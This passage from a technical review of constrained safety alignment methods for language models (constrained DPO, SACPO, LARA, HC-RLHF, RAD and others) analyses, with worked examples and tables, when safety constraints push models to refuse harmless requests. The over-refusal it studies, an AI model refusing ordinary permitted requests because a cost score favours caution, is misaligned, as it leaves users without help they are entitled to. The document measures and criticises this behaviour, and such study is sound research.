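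Constrained DPO at $\lambda=1$ scores 2.5 points higher than Beaver-v1 on reward and slightly lower on harmlessness, but the two models had different starting points. The published samples include one fairly innocent prompt, about accidentally kicking a classmate. None of the three models refused it, but one prompt is little evidence of how they would handle XSTest.

A shortcut in the implementation could make over-refusal begin more abruptly as $\lambda$ rises. In the theory, preference labels are drawn at random with probability $P_\lambda$, but in the experiment the response with the higher combined score was always labeled as preferred. In the earlier bleach example, refusing loses 3 points of reward and saves 4 points of cost. Random labels would therefore favor the refusal with probability $\sigma(4\lambda-3)$, which is 49% at $\lambda=0.74$ and 51% at $\lambda=0.76$. With the shortcut,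 the label favors the answer every time at 0.74 and the refusal every time at 0.76.

### Using safety rankings without a cost model

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* avoids relabeling. It first trains a model $\pi_R$ on the helpfulness rankings with ordinary DPO. It then solves the best-policy formula for cost instead of reward and substitutes the result into the Bradley-Terry model for the safety rankings. The reference model cancels, and the loss for a safer response $y_s$ and a more harmful response $y_h$ simplifies to

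$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s|x)}{\pi_R(y_s|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h|x)}{\pi_R(y_h|x)}\right]\right)$$

This is ordinary DPO on the safety rankings, with the helpful model $\pi_R$ as the reference and a KL strength of $\beta/\lambda$. A larger multiplier $\lambda$ therefore weakens the penalty for moving away from the helpful model.

In the theoretical version, annotators label samples from each new policy as safe or unsafe, and the estimated cost moves $\lambda$ up or down. The guarantee covers a policy picked at random from all the rounds, so it has the same gap as other averaged guarantees. The guarantee also depends on how well the preference data cover the policies' responses.

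The experiments mostly fix $\lambda$ at 1, 2, 3 or 4 instead of searching for it. They use a reproduction of Alpaca-7B and about 27,000 pairs from the Safe RLHF data. An adaptive version starts from the model trained at $\lambda=2$ and runs for only 20 steps, with a released cost model in place of annotators. In its plot, $\lambda$ rises while cost is above the limit and then falls, as it should under the rule, but 20 steps are too few to show that the multiplier settles. The multiplier's learning rate was 0.5, the same rate Li and colleagues chose to make standard training unstable.

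The adaptive version's results are also hard to interpret. The paper describes it as a large improvement, but in a separate test of different cost limits, it scored −9.96 for reward and 3.05 for average cost at the chosen limit of 1.495. The fixed version with $\lambda=3$ did much better on both, with a reward of 0.14 and a cost of −10.60. In the same test, raising the limit by only 0.005 changed the adaptive version's reward by almost 6 points. Either the table contains an error or the adaptive version is very unstable.

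### Computing the multiplier before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, find $\lambda$ first and then train the model once. Their method relies on the dual function $D(\lambda)$, the highest value that any policy can give the Lagrangian at a given $\lambda$:

$$D(\lambda)=\max_\pi\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R-\lambda(C-L)\big]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}$$

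The earlier derivation of the best policy already gives the maximum for one prompt, which is $\beta\log Z(x)$. Averaging over prompts and restoring the constant $\lambda L$ gives

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,e^{(R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y))/\beta}\right]+\lambda L$$

The inner average uses responses from the reference model only, so a developer can sample and score them once and then try any number of multipliers without training anything. Differentiating gives

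$$D'(\lambda)=L-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[C],\qquad D''(\lambda)=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(C)\big]\ge0$$

where $\pi_\lambda$ is the best policy at that multiplier. The second derivative is never negative, so $D$ is convex and the average cost never rises as $\lambda$ rises. The right multiplier minimises $D$. If it is above zero, it is where the average cost equals the limit.

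The earlier two-request example shows how simple the search becomes. Harmless and harmful requests are equally common, the limit is 0, $\beta=1$, and the search starts halfway between 0 and 2.

| λ tried | Average cost | Refuses the harmless request | Complies with the harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.35 | 73% | 2% |
| 0.5 | +1.75 | 27% | 88% |
| 0.75 | −2.39 | 50% | 27% |
| 0.625 | −0.02 | 38% | 62% |

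Four trials are enough to find the multiplier almost exactly, and the policy doesn't oscillate during the search because no policy has been trained yet. But the resulting policy still refuses the harmless request 38% of the time. The exact solution of the averaged constraint has that refusal rate, so a better search method can't remove it.

Huang and colleagues illustrated the calculation with Alpaca-7B, using 128 responses to each of 1,000 Safe RLHF prompts and the first-round Safe RLHF cost model. The search converged quickly at several limits. With a small $\beta$, though, a few samples can dominate the estimate of $\lambda$. At $\beta=0.1$, a response whose combined score is 1 point higher gets about 22,000 times the weight, so the estimate may depend mainly on the highest-scoring response sampled for each prompt.

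They also replaced the fixed limit with a margin, which requires the trained model to be safer than the reference model by a chosen amount. This removes one effect of a faulty cost model. If the cost model adds 3 points to every response to an alarming prompt, both models' average costs rise equally, so the error no longer tightens the constraint. Errors that vary with the response remain. A margin can also make an already safe model more cautious, because it requires an improvement whatever the starting level.

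After finding $\lambda$, the method trains the model with either reward and safety models (MoCAN) or preference data (PECAN). The primal-dual DPO paper reproduced PECAN at $\lambda=3.2$, which it reports as PECAN's best setting, and its own method scored better on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Choosing the trade-off by hand

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, justify SACPO's separate steps for helpfulness and safety by splitting the exponential in the best-policy formula:

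$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}_{\text{proportional to }\pi_R(y|x)}\;e^{-\lambda C(x,y)/\beta}$$

A developer can therefore train for helpfulness first, then use the resulting model as the reference model and train for safety with a KL strength of $\beta/\lambda$. In theory, the order of the steps doesn't matter, and each step can use a different algorithm. If both steps use DPO and helpfulness comes first, the safety loss is identical to the one in primal-dual DPO. Any difference between the two methods at the same fixed $\lambda$ must then come from other settings, such as the learning rate.

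SACPO has no multiplier to oscillate, but somebody has to choose $\beta/\lambda$. The released model used 0.025 with $\beta=0.1$, which corresponds to $\lambda=4$.

A small example shows how much that choice can matter. Suppose annotators compare a good answer with a refusal of the same harmless request. The numbers are invented: 80% find the answer more helpful, and 60% rank the refusal as safer. In Bradley-Terry terms, the answer has a reward advantage of $\ln(0.8/0.2)\approx1.39$ and an extra cost of $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. If the original model gives both responses equally often, the best policy refuses with probability

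$$\sigma\left(\frac{0.41\lambda-1.39}{\beta}\right)$$

At $\beta=0.1$, the best policy refuses about 15% of the time for $\lambda=3$ and 91% for $\lambda=4$. A modest increase in a hand-picked $\lambda$ therefore makes the model usually refuse, even though annotators strongly preferred the answer for helpfulness and only slightly preferred the refusal for safety. The change would probably be less sharp in practice, because real training stops well short of the best policy.

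Wachi and colleagues report that SACPO improved both the helpfulness and harmlessness of Alpaca-7B more than Safe RLHF did. They also say that Safe RLHF "often suffers" from exaggerated safety behaviors, in which a model gives harmless but unhelpful responses. But Shi and colleagues measured refusal rates of just under 7% for Beaver without a system prompt, which doesn't fit "often" very well. SACPO's higher helpfulness score also doesn't directly measure exaggerated safety behaviors.

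SafeDPO, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2025, needs no multiplier. According to the primal-dual DPO paper, SafeDPO finds pairs in which the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe. It makes the safe response the preferred one in those pairs, then runs DPO on the modified data.

Unlike the methods with a multiplier, SafeDPO keeps the helpfulness ranking whenever both responses are safe, so a good answer is preferred to a refusal however much safer annotators consider the refusal. The swap therefore removes the linear reward for extra caution, much as RePO's per-response penalty does. But SafeDPO still depends on the safety labels. If annotators mark a refusal as safe and mistakenly mark a good answer about lock-picking as unsafe, the swap makes the refusal the preferred response, with no $\lambda$ to weaken the effect of the mistake.

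Two teams have run SafeDPO themselves and compared it with other methods. One team found that it did worse than primal-dual DPO on Alpaca-7B, but they left out a round of supervised fine-tuning that Kim and colleagues had used. The other team compared it with a method that changes how a model chooses its responses.

### Applying the multiplier while the model writes

LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), leaves the model's weights unchanged. It calibrates $\lambda$ with the same dual function that Huang and colleagues use, then uses $R-\lambda C$ to choose among responses. Its main version, best-of-$n$ sampling, generates 20 responses per prompt and picks the one with the highest $R-\lambda C$.

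For calibration, the team sampled 20 responses to each of 2,000 BeaverTails prompts and found $\lambda$ by binary search. They repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts, which took about two minutes. As a precaution, they used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting values of $\lambda$ in case later prompts were harder.

The paper also proves a bound on the calibration error, but the bound is too loose to be useful here. Even with rewards and costs between −1 and 1, $\beta=1$ and $\lambda \le 1$, it guarantees nothing unless there are more than 9 million responses per prompt. The resampling is a better guide to how uncertain the multiplier is.

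Chittepu and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, both fine-tuned on Alpaca data, using reward and cost models trained on BeaverTails. They describe training the cost model on rankings alone. If so, a cost of zero has no fixed meaning, and the limits they chose, −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, don't separate safe responses from unsafe ones. Tightening the limit for Llama had the following effect.

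| Cost limit | Calibrated λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | n/a |

LARA met every achievable limit, but moving the limit from −4 to −4.5 raised $\lambda$ almost thirtyfold and lowered the average cost by only 0.39. Wachi and colleagues explain the jump with a bound showing that the optimal multiplier can't exceed the reward lost by switching to some strictly safe policy, divided by how far that policy's cost lies below the limit. As the limit approaches the lowest cost the model can reach, that distance shrinks to zero and the bound no longer keeps $\lambda$ small. A developer who sets the limit slightly too low could therefore get an extremely cautious model with almost no gain in measured safety.

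The calibration isn't exact for best-of-20 either. The theory assumes that responses with higher scores become more likely, whereas best-of-20 always picks the highest-scoring one. With $\lambda=0$, the average cost was −3.503, which already met a limit of −3.5, yet LARA chose a multiplier of about 0.07.

Always taking the top response can also turn rare refusals into common ones. In the bleach example at $\lambda=1$, refusing scores 5 and answering scores 4. If the model refuses 5% of the time, the chance of at least one refusal among 20 samples is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, and LARA would return a refusal in all of those cases. At $\lambda=0.6$, answering scores 3.2 and refusing scores 2.6, so LARA would return an answer whenever the samples included one.

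LARA makes this problem easier to study because a developer can change $\lambda$ without retraining. They could measure refusals of harmless requests at many values of $\lambda$ while keeping the same model, reward model and cost model.

### Did the learned scores improve?

The results on helpfulness and harm are mixed. Constrained DPO and SACPO compared well with Safe RLHF in their own papers, although SACPO did less well in the RePO experiments. Safe RLHF did better in two later comparisons.

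In the primal-dual DPO study, Beaver-v3 beat the new method on Safe RLHF test prompts, as judged by both learned models and GPT-4. The new method did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. It also ran on a single GPU, while Safe RLHF used eight.

In the LARA study's tests on Llama-3.2-3B, its own Safe RLHF run had the best overall combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. The released Safe RLHF reward and cost models and GPT-4o-mini judged responses to 1,024 BeaverTails test prompts. LARA's best-of-20 version came closest to the Safe RLHF run among the methods that don't change the model's weights. The reward and cost models rated it more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, while GPT-4o-mini rated the two about equal.

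Chittepu and colleagues also tried versions that use the combined score to guide the choice of each token. On Llama, the learned models rated all of them both less helpful and less harmful than the starting model. Either over-refusal or garbled text could produce those scores. Two of the methods score unfinished responses in ways that Chittepu and colleagues consider unreliable.

These helpfulness scores are a poor guide to over-refusal because most of the prompts are sensitive. GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73 across methods and multipliers, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of best-of-20 barely changed between $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=2$. The primal-dual DPO paper reports the same pattern with GPT-4, which tended to rate safer models as more helpful on safety-sensitive questions. A judge like that could give a high helpfulness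 score to a model that refuses well.

The results for constrained DPO, primal-dual DPO and LARA don't include a refusal rate on harmless requests, such as those in XSTest. A steadier multiplier might well reduce refusals caused by overshoot, but these results can't confirm it.

### Caution that remains with a steady multiplier

Constrained DPO, primal-dual DPO, one-shot alignment, SACPO and LARA all use the combined score $R-\lambda C$, so making a harmless response even more harmless still raises its score, and a refusal can still score highest if its cost is low enough. The theory behind these methods assumes that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit, and both Wachi and colleagues and the primal-dual DPO paper give a model that refuses unsafe requests as an example. Only the reward, not the constraint, distinguishes such a model from one that also refuses harmless requests.

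Errors in the safety data also remain. Constrained DPO and LARA use a learned cost model, so a wrong cost estimate changes which response they rank higher. SACPO and primal-dual DPO can learn directly from human rankings, which removes one source of error. But if annotators often rank refusals as safer than good answers, the policy still learns that preference.

DPO has an advantage over PPO here because it trains on stored answers, which the policy doesn't have to generate itself. It can therefore make the policy more likely to answer a harmless request that it has almost stopped answering. This works only if the dataset contains such a request with a good answer. BeaverTails drew its questions from red-team prompts, so it may have few harmless requests that look dangerous. For those, the policy has to generalise from pairs in which alarming words usually did signal danger.

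An experiment in the primal-dual DPO paper suggests how having little helpfulness data can affect a model. The team trained the helpful model on smaller and smaller shares of the data and kept $\lambda$ at 3.

| Share of helpfulness data | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.14 | −10.60 |
| 10% | −0.02 | −11.51 |
| 5% | −0.40 | −11.76 |
| 1% | −0.69 | −12.12 |

With less information about helpfulness, the final model scored as less helpful and more harmless, even though the multiplier did not change. The same could happen on a small scale for any type of harmless request that the helpfulness data barely cover. The paper proposes collecting new preferences during training, with a bonus for responses that the data cover poorly, but its experiments don't test that version.

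## Do stricter safety guarantees lead to more refusal?

A stricter safety guarantee leads to more refusal if refusing is the easiest way to lower the cost score, but not necessarily if the model can give a useful answer that scores just as low. HC-RLHF and RAD, two methods from the group behind LARA, replace Safe RLHF's limit on average cost with stricter requirements. Neither paper measured refusals of harmless requests, so the evidence is indirect.

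A limit on average cost has two weaknesses. Training estimates the average from a sample, so a model can appear to meet the limit but exceed it on other prompts. The average can also hide rare, severe harm through safety compensation, where low-cost responses offset high-cost ones. For example, 99 responses with a cost of −2 would more than offset one with a cost of 50.

### HC-RLHF adds a margin and a final test

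Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address the sampling problem. Their method, HC-RLHF, belongs to the Seldonian framework, a family of algorithms that must keep the probability of returning an unsafe solution below a chosen value $\delta$. It works as follows:

1. The developer splits the prompts into a training set and a held-out set.
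2. Training maximises reward while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of average cost within the limit.
3. The finished model responds to the held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the responses.
4. If an upper bound on the average cost is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the original model.

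The upper bound comes from Student's t-test:

$$U=\bar C+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

Here $\bar C$ is the average cost of the $m$ held-out responses, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $t$ is a multiplier that depends on the chosen confidence. With $\delta=0.1$ and at least a few hundred responses, $t$ is about 1.28. The table assumes a standard deviation of 10, roughly the spread of Beaver-v1's costs in the constrained DPO experiment, and a cost limit of 0.

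| Held-out responses | Safety margin | Highest average cost that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.29 | −1.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | −0.41 |
| 4,000 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 16,000 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

Quadrupling the data halves the margin. The t-test assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is reasonable for thousands of responses. Chittepu and colleagues also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only a known range of costs but requires a larger margin. If costs ranged from −30 to 30, the margin for 4,000 responses would be about 1.0 instead of 0.2.

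### The margin during training is much larger

A margin of 0.2 would hardly change how a model behaves. But the training step uses a different margin, $K$ times the standard deviation of the costs, where

$$K=4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt B}+2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}}{\sqrt m}$$

and $B$ is the batch size. The factors 4 and 2 are settings that Chittepu and colleagues chose by experiment. They inflate the margin because training checks the constraint again and again on the same data, which makes it easy to be overconfident.

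With 4,000 held-out prompts and a standard deviation of 10, the margin is about 10 points if the batch size $B$ is 32 and about 5 points if it is 128. The paper doesn't make clear whether $B$ counts the 32 responses on each device or the 128 across all four. Almost all of the margin comes from the first term, so collecting more held-out data would lower it by at most 0.4 points. HC-RLHF therefore trains toward an average cost several points below the limit, much as Dai and colleagues did when they lowered their limit to −3.

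Penalising the standard deviation also changes the price of each response's cost. Differentiating the penalty with respect to a response's cost $C$ gives

$$\lambda\left(1+K\,\frac{C-\mu}{S}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $S$ are the current average and standard deviation. Safe RLHF charges $\lambda$ per point everywhere. HC-RLHF charges more for responses with above-average costs and less for those with below-average costs.

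This could increase or reduce refusal in the earlier bleach example, where answering costs −2 and refusing costs −6. Suppose the average cost is −10, with $S=10$ and $K=0.5$. Both costs are above average, so training treats the 4-point gap as 5.2 points, and refusing becomes the better choice at $\lambda=0.58$ instead of 0.75. A good answer that the cost model scores as slightly risky therefore faces a larger penalty relative to refusing than it would under Safe RLHF at the same $\lambda$. If the two costs were −14 and −18, however, the same gap would count as only 2.8 points.

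### What HC-RLHF achieved

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B after first fine-tuning them on Alpaca data. The cost model scored at least 97% of HC-RLHF's responses as safe. GPT-4o-mini then compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 100 unseen test prompts.

| Model | Criterion | HC-RLHF wins | Ties | HC-RLHF loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
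| Llama3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The stricter method, HC-RLHF, did better than Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and its advantage was clearer in helpfulness. This suggests that a stricter constraint doesn't have to make a model less useful. But the constraint may not have caused the improvement, because HC-RLHF also used REINFORCE for training, while the Safe RLHF code uses PPO. A judge may also count a well-explained refusal as helpful, as GPT-4 seemed to do in the primal-dual DPO study.

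To check the guarantee, the team trained Qwen2-1.5B 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, with a limit of 0 and $\delta=0.1$. All 30 models passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a large separate set. This fits the guaranteed failure rate of at most 10%, since a true rate of 10% would produce no failures in 30 trials only about 4% of the time. But the test never rejected a model, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test detects unsafe models.

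In a second experiment, Llama3.2-3B was trained with each method once at each of five limits. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. HC-RLHF's large training margin would explain this. A developer could probably get a similar result from Safe RLHF by setting a lower limit, but would have to guess how much lower.

### A guarantee about scores

A failure probability of 10% means that, over repeated runs on fresh data, the algorithm returns a model whose average cost exceeds the limit at most 10% of the time. It doesn't mean that 90% of responses are harmless. The guarantee covers only an average, so safety compensation can still occur. The guarantee also assumes that users send prompts like those in the held-out set, but Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

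Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on rankings alone, so a score of zero has no fixed relation to harm. The test can show with high confidence that the average score is below zero, but not that the responses are harmless. Even if zero did mark the boundary between harmless and harmful responses, the cost model's other errors would remain.

Nothing in the guarantee limits caution, either. A model that refused every request would pass if the cost model gave refusals low scores.

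### RAD constrains the whole range of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second weakness of an average, that it can hide severe harms. Its method, RAD, aims for first-order stochastic dominance, which means the trained policy should be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost.

One way to check this is to sort each model's costs from lowest to highest and compare them position by position. These positions are quantiles. If $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ and $Q_\pi(q)$ are the two models' costs at quantile $q$, RAD requires

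$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q),\,0\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

The weights $w(q)$ set how much each part of the range matters, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the requirement during training. Like Huang and colleagues' margin, the requirement compares two models' costs, so it doesn't depend on where zero is on the cost scale.

This requirement is weaker than dominance, because it counts improvements and ignores places where the policy gets worse. Take four equally likely costs, equal weights and $\kappa=10$:

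| Model | Lowest cost | Second | Third | Highest cost | Improvement counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −6 | −2 | 2 | 6 | n/a |
| Policy A | −16 | −12 | −8 | −4 | 10 |
| Policy B | −26 | −12 | −8 | 12 | 10 |

Policy B meets the requirement even though its worst response has twice the cost of the reference model's. Chittepu and colleagues note that the measure alone doesn't establish dominance, and say that such reversals typically shrink toward zero as training converges.

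The weights on the cost quantiles affect over-refusal. With equal weights and no reversals, the requirement is a limit on average cost, so training still rewards making harmless responses score even lower. Another choice puts all the weight on the most costly tenth of responses, whose average cost is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). During training, a response earns a bonus for each tracked quantile that its cost doesn't exceed. Under CVaR weighting, a harmless answer with a cost of −2 and a refusal with a cost of −6 earn the same bonus if both lie below the worst tenth, so the constraint doesn't favor the refusal.

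### How RAD compared with Safe RLHF

The team trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven sets of weights, using three random seeds for each. They set $\kappa=10$ and gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10 because the reference model's average cost was about 0. In the table, value at risk (VaR) concentrates weight around the 90th percentile, and the last four sets of weights increase gradually toward the highest costs. The team used the cost model to measure the safe share on BeaverTails test prompts, and GPT-4o-mini to judge harmlessness on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests.

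| Weights | Safe responses | Reward against Safe RLHF | HarmBench wins / losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF itself | 93% | n/a | n/a |
| Equal | 92% | Similar | 38.0% / 39.8% |
| VaR | 88% | Lower | 39.6% / 31.8% |
| CVaR | 97% | Lower | 28.6% / 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | Lower | 34.2% / 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% | Similar | 24.7% / 25.5% |
| Power | 96% | Similar | 30.4% / 20.7% |
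| Exponential | 96% | Similar | 28.0% / 19.9% |

Only some versions of RAD were safer than Safe RLHF. The power and exponential versions look best, since they were safer on both tests without losing reward. The equal-weight version did about as well as Safe RLHF, as the theory would predict, and the VaR version's results varied widely between seeds. As with HC-RLHF, the training algorithm also differed from Safe RLHF's.

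The CVaR version had the most safe responses but won fewer reward comparisons than Safe RLHF. This could be because it refused more often or because it gave fewer harmful answers that the reward model scored highly. Its average cost was also higher than Safe RLHF's, even though more of its responses were safe, so making a model safer evidently doesn't require minimizing average cost.

CVaR has a drawback once the model is fairly safe. If 97% of responses are harmless, about 70% of the worst tenth are harmless too. These are likely to include good answers to harmless but alarming requests, because such answers tend to have higher cost scores than refusals. If the model still cannot achieve the required improvement at that stage, training will most heavily penalize the answers that developers want to keep.

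Others have used CVaR to fine-tune language models without a separate cost limit. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes risk-averse RLHF as maximising average reward over the worst fraction of responses. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this did better than standard RLHF at changing the sentiment of text and reducing toxicity, with a small loss of fluency. These tasks don't test whether a model refuses harmless requests. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that the approach can also waste data, because simple sampling discards every response outside the tail. With a cut-off at the worst tenth, only about 13 responses in a batch of 128 would be used.

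### When a stricter limit produces refusals

The earlier household-cleaner example shows why strictness and refusal don't always rise together. The dangerous explanation costs 4, the careful answer −1 and the refusal −3. Without a KL penalty, the best policy at each limit is:

| Cost limit | Dangerous explanation | Careful answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| −1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
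| −2 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| −3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Tightening the limit from 0 to −1 removes the dangerous explanation and causes no refusals. Below −1, there is no harm left to remove, so the policy can only meet the limit by refusing.

Stricter safety guarantees lead to more refusal only on prompts where the cost model gives refusing a lower cost than answering carefully. HC-RLHF's training margin of 5 to 10 points could easily make the constraint too strict for careful answers to meet, but that depends on how its cost model scores them.

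### Limiting refusals directly

A developer could also add a second constraint, such as a maximum refusal rate on harmless prompts. Its multiplier would rise when the policy refused too many of those prompts. Li and colleagues describe constrained RLHF with a set of multipliers, so a method for this exists.

In the earlier two-request example, with equal shares, $\beta=1$ and a cost limit of −3, adding a 5% limit on harmless refusals changes the best policy:

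| Constraints | λ | Refuses the harmless request | Complies with the harmful request | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost only | 0.79 | 54% | 18% | 0.41 |
| Cost and refusal | 1.01 | 5% | 2% | 0.49 |

The policy can no longer lower its average cost by refusing the harmless request, so it has to refuse the harmful one more often. Both kinds of error fall, and the reward rises slightly. The policy also moves further from the reference model, which is why it didn't reach this solution before. The limits on cost and harmless refusals can also conflict. The lowest average cost possible with 5% harmless refusals is −3.1, so at a cost limit of −3.2 no policy would satisfy both, and the multipliers would keep increasing.

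*Every Sample Counts* uses a supervised method that limits the probability of refusal separately for each training prompt and gives each limit its own multiplier. If the model keeps refusing a harmless prompt, the penalty for that prompt grows without affecting the penalties for others. The penalty disappears once an example meets its limit comfortably, so training gains nothing by going further. A relaxed version lets the model miss some limits in exchange for a penalty, which is useful if a label is wrong or a prompt is unusually hard.

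In the experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned with separate limits refused all the held-out unsafe prompts, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with an average limit or another baseline lowered the win rate by 9%, so here the stricter form of constraint reduced helpfulness less. In a separate task, ranking search results, tightening the average limit left the worst violations almost unchanged.

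AlpacaEval has the same gap as Alpaca's training data. The main results also don't include a refusal rate on harmless prompts that look dangerous, even though the method explicitly limits refusals during training.

*OPIUM* (2026) measures refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, though it changes a model's internal activations instead of training it under a cost limit. Adding a standard "refusal vector" to those activations pushes the model toward refusing. OPIUM optimises the intervention for two objectives, to keep the model refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. The test used 318 harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals and 320 harmful requests from HarmBench.

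| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Fully answers harmless prompts | Complies with harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| Standard refusal vector | 38.4% | 14.1% |
| OPIUM | 61.3% | 27.5% |

The standard vector made the model safer but also much more likely to refuse or only partly answer harmless requests. OPIUM reversed that side effect but lost almost three quarters of the safety gain. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the share of full answers only from 39.0% to 41.0%. A second objective can reduce over-refusal, but it didn't eliminate the trade-off in this test.
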